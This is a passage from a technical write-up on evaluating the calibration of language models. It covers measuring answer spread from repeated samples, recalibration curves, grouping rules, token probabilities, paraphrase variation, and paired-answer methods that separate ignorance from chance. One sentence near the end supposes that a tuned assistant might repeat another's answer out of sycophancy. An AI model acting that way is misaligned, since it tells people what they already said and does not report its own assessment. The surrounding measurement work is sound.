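The analyst should estimate the spread before recalibration as the fraction of sample pairs that disagree. If ten samples contain seven "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Nice", 23 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the estimate is 0.51. Inserting the shares into the formula would give 0.46, and that method underestimates the spread on average.

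Step 4 uses separate sets of samples because reusing the same samples would overestimate the top answer's share. Separate sets underestimate it instead, because the first set sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias. Its approximation implies that, with 50 samples in the first set, the bias lowers the average share by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

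By the same approximation, separate samples give a closer estimate of the true share of the model's favourite answer than reused samples only when the two leading answers are within about 9 points of each other. Separate samples are still the better choice here, because they give an unbiased estimate of the share for the answer that the analyst marks. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on five commercial models and three sets of open questions, including Humanity's Last Exam. For most combinations of model and question set, the version with separate samples had a lower calibration error than the models' stated confidence.

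Open questions usually have more than two possible answers, so the top answer's accuracy doesn't fully determine the spread. If the top answer is right with probability *c*, the spread is at least 2*c*(1 − *c*), which occurs when one other answer has all the remaining probability. It approaches 1 − *c*² when many answers share the remainder. At 75% accuracy the limits are close, 0.375 and 0.438. At 20% they are 0.32 and 0.96, and using the lower one would make the model look better informed than one that is right half the time. A reasonable compromise is to divide the remaining probability among the other answers in proportion to their sampled shares, and to report the limits as well when those answers are rare.

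The recalibration curve can also take several forms. In *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) conclude from their experiments that the choice should depend on which calibration error matters. This measure of spread comes from the Brier loss, so the analyst should pick the curve with the lowest Brier loss on held-out questions.

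Sumit and colleagues recalibrated a self-trained model without needing correct answers, by choosing the temperature that restored the average entropy of the corrected starting model. In all but one of their training variants, the resulting calibration error was within 0.010 of the error from fitting the temperature to correct answers. However, the method assumes that none of the fall in spread was earned, so it can't separate earned confidence from overconfidence. It works when accuracy hardly changes, as in their experiment, but in the worked example it would reset the tuned model's confidence to 60%, although its answers are right 75% of the time.

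### Dependence on the questions and the grouping

The split may reflect the question set as much as the model. If the questions are easy, the base model's samples already agree, so tuning has little spread to remove. If the question writers kept only questions that a related model got wrong, the tuned model will look overconfident even if it isn't. A curve fitted on trivia may also be wrong for medicine. Jin and colleagues make a similar argument about temperatures fitted to a single dataset.

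To test whether the excess concentration is similar across subjects, the analyst can hold out whole subjects instead of random questions. If the curve fitted on history and geography also corrects the model's confidence in biology, the excess is fairly general. If not, each subject needs its own figures, because an average would depend on how many questions came from each. With 1,000 questions, the earned part of 0.105 in the worked example would have a standard error of about 0.015 or less. Splitting those questions among ten subjects, with 100 in each, would give only rough results per subject.

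The choice of grouping rule can change the result even more. The share of TruthfulQA questions on which all of a tuned model's answers fell into one group ranged from under 10% to 79%, depending on which rule Liu used. Two rules of the same type can also disagree. When Liu grouped answers by comparing their embeddings, all ten answers fell into one group on 78% of 50 questions with one embedding model and on 92% with another. On a sample of questions where this method had found a single group, only 19% of the answer pairs implied each other.

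A rule for matching answers that is too strict counts equivalent answers as different and hides overconfidence. If the rule is too loose, it can group a wrong answer with a right one, which raises both measured agreement and apparent accuracy. Base models also tend to vary their wording more than tuned models do, so a strict rule exaggerates how much tuning reduced the spread of answers.

Recalibrating both models corrects part of this. For example, a strict rule might split one answer into several wordings and reduce the base model's top share from 60% to 45%. If that answer is still the most common and is right 60% of the time, the calibration curve maps 45% back to 60%. The earned part is therefore less sensitive to grouping than the total fall. The excess concentration remains sensitive because it depends directly on how often the tuned model's samples agree. It should be calculated under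 both a strict and a loose rule, and a person should check a sample of the pairs on which the rules differ. If the two results are far apart, the questions probably need shorter answers.

### When nearly all the samples agree

Recalibration fails when a tuned model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question. The most common answer then makes up 100% of the samples for every question, so the recalibration curve can only replace that 100% with the model's overall accuracy, which assigns every question the same probability.

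Suppose a calibrated base model gives its favoured answer 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the rest, for an average spread of 0.295. Tuning leaves the favoured answers unchanged but makes the model give them every time. They are right on 75% of the questions, so the recalibrated spread is 0.375. The earned part is 0.295 − 0.375 = −0.080. It is negative because the model's samples no longer separate the easy questions from the hard ones. This doesn't show that the model lost knowledge, since it may still have that information in another form.

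Token probabilities can show differences in confidence that repeated sampling misses. For the starting model in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the chosen option had a probability of at least 99.9999% on 283 of the 600 questions. A hundred samples would almost certainly agree on every one of these. But when the researchers kept the log probabilities at full precision, no two questions were tied. Across all 600 questions, the AUROC was 0.711, which means the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well.

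How well token probabilities detect errors varies by task. On school mathematics problems, Liu found that the highest token entropy in an answer detected Qwen3-14B's errors with an AUROC of 0.724, but the length of the answer alone did better, at 0.849. On TruthfulQA, average token entropy was close to chance.

If a model reasons before answering, the token probabilities of its final answer are nearly useless for measuring its confidence. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) measured them after the reasoning, which often already contained a phrase such as "the correct answer is 3", so the models were largely copying an answer they had already written. The average entropy was 0.054 bits for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.001 bits for DeepSeek-V3.1.

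Stated confidence is available for almost any model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that it mixes whether the model has information about its own uncertainty with whether it puts that information into words accurately. Recalibration can correct numbers that are consistently too high, but it can't help if the model states 95% for right and wrong answers alike.

The analyst can also ask the model to list the possible answers with percentages, which can reveal alternatives that never appear in the samples. But tuned models often list percentages that differ from how often they give each answer, so the percentages may reflect which questions people generally find hard. In that case they would still help predict errors, but they would be weak evidence of the model's own answer distribution.

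The analyst can test all these signals the same way. The analyst fits a formula on half the questions to predict from the signals whether the model's answer is right, then applies it to the other half. If the formula recovered the example's division into 95% and 55%, the recalibrated spread would fall from 0.375 to 0.295 and the earned part would rise from −0.080 to zero. Zero is correct because tuning didn't change the model's accuracy on any question.

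The formula might predict which questions are hard without drawing on the model's knowledge, for example by using the fact that long answers tend to be wrong. A second formula that uses only the question's subject and length provides a baseline, and only the first formula's improvement over that baseline is evidence about the model. The base model needs the same treatment, or the tuned model will benefit from extra signals that the base model never had.

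### Models without a public base version

Most commercial developers don't release their base models. An analyst can still measure the excess concentration (0.375 − 0.095 in the worked example), because it depends only on the tuned model's samples and accuracy. But without the base model, the analyst can't calculate the earned part or tell how much of the overconfidence came from tuning.

One way to separate earned confidence from overconfidence is to mix items with known odds in with the factual questions. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) is a benchmark built around uncertainty that is known exactly. An analyst could also write items such as "A bag holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and someone has drawn one. What colour is it?" If a model answers "red" in more than 70% of samples, the extra agreement can't come from better information, but the model may always answer "red" because it is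 the best guess. The item should therefore also ask for the probability that the guess is right, and a well-calibrated model should answer 70%.

Where users can change the temperature, sampling at several temperatures can reveal answers that rarely appear at temperature 1. Suppose the odds of a one-token answer over its only alternative are 1,000 to 1 at temperature 1. A hundred samples at that temperature have about a 10% chance of including the alternative. At temperature 2, the odds fall to about 32 to 1 and the chance rises to about 96%. The analyst can fit the recalibration curve to the shares at temperature 2, so the method sometimes works even when all the samples at temperature 1 agree.

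With longer answers, a high temperature also adds errors in wording and reasoning, so evaluators have to check accuracy at each setting. The extra variation can be modest. In Liu's test of 50 questions with five samples each, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 62% to 38%.

Paraphrases show whether agreement depends on the wording of the prompt. If a model always answers A to one wording and always B to another, the spread within each wording is zero, but the spread of the combined answers is 0.5. In general,

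spread of combined answers = average spread within wordings + variation between wordings.

A large second term means that the answer depends on how the question is worded, even if the samples for one wording all agree. But rewording can also change what a question means. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) warns that comparing answers to reworded questions mixes ambiguity in the question with gaps in the model's knowledge. A model may answer equivalent wordings differently because it doesn't know the answer, and it may give the same answer under different interpretations, which hides a real ambiguity. The paper's method looks for ambiguity in the possible interpretations before the model answers, and an analyst could use a similar step to remove unclear questions.

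That step is needed even when the samples agree. Goloburda and colleagues found that models can settle on one interpretation of an under-specified question and answer consistently. Uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on wrong answers to clear ones. In some models, stated confidence detected the problem better than these scores did.

Finally, every sample needs its own reasoning. If the analyst samples 100 final answers from one line of reasoning, the answers will agree because they share that reasoning. Generating each sample in a separate call avoids this, but it costs more and can make a model look underconfident when careless mistakes scatter its wrong answers. Recalibration corrects this underconfidence as long as the analyst grades the majority answer.

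### Separating ignorance from chance with pairs of answers

The split so far doesn't show whether the remaining spread comes from ignorance or from chance. A model that gives heads 50% might know that the coin is fair, or it might be unable to tell whether the coin lands heads nine times in ten or tails nine times in ten. It would be calibrated in both cases, and tossing any number of different coins once each wouldn't distinguish the two.

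*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) separates earned confidence from overconfidence by training a model to predict pairs of answers. The training data contain two independent true answers to each question. The model predicts the first, is given it, and then predicts the second. The first answer helps the model predict the second unless the model's probabilities are already correct.

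With the fair coin, the model predicts 50% heads before and after seeing a toss. With the biased coins, it starts at 50%, but one head makes it likely that this coin favours heads. The chance of a second head becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Johnson and colleagues multiply the first probability by the increase, which gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.16. This equals the average squared difference between the model's 50% and the true probability, since the two always differ by 0.40. They prove that the equality holds for any model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated.

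Adding these products over all the answers splits the spread:

spread = chance that two true answers differ + ignorance.

For the biased coins this is 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32, and for the fair coin it is 0.50 = 0.50 + 0. For a question with one correct answer, the two true answers always match, so all of the spread comes from ignorance.

The method needs two independent answers from the real source, such as two people's labels for the same image or two randomly chosen respondents' answers to the same survey question. Two samples from the model can't replace them. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that with one true answer per question, training on pairs can estimate only the total uncertainty. A one-off event such as an election has only one result, so the split would need further assumptions there.

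Johnson and colleagues tested the method on images that more than 50 people had each labelled, using models to predict how the labels would divide. The better of their two models estimated its own squared error at 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which used disagreement between the networks to estimate its error, gave 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. Agreement between models can therefore be a poor measure of how much they know.

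They also trained a 19-million-parameter language model to make true statements about the digits of π. For each statement, they divided its probability before the model saw it by its probability afterwards. If predictions of pairs are calibrated, 1 minus this ratio is an upper limit on the average rate of false statements. The limit generally held. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements produced ratios of 10,000 or more.

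This would be harder to apply to a tuned assistant, because the proofs require calibrated predictions of pairs and tuning often damages calibration. An assistant that sees someone else's answer might also repeat it out of sycophancy, which would look like ignorance. Fine-tuning on pairs could fix this but would change the model under test.

For yes-or-no questions, there is a way to measure the error without retraining. Code the two true answers as *y*₁ and *y*₂, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *p* be the model's probability of yes. The average of

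(*y*₁ − *p*)(*y*₂ − *p*)

is the average squared distance between *p* and the true probability, because the chance variations in two independent answers cancel out. Johnson and colleagues use this product to build error limits that are valid even for a miscalibrated model. If *p* comes from samples, each bracket should use a separate half of them. An analyst could apply this to a model that plays survey respondents, with two real people's answers to each question, and measure how far its answer frequencies are from the population's without knowing the population's exact percentages.
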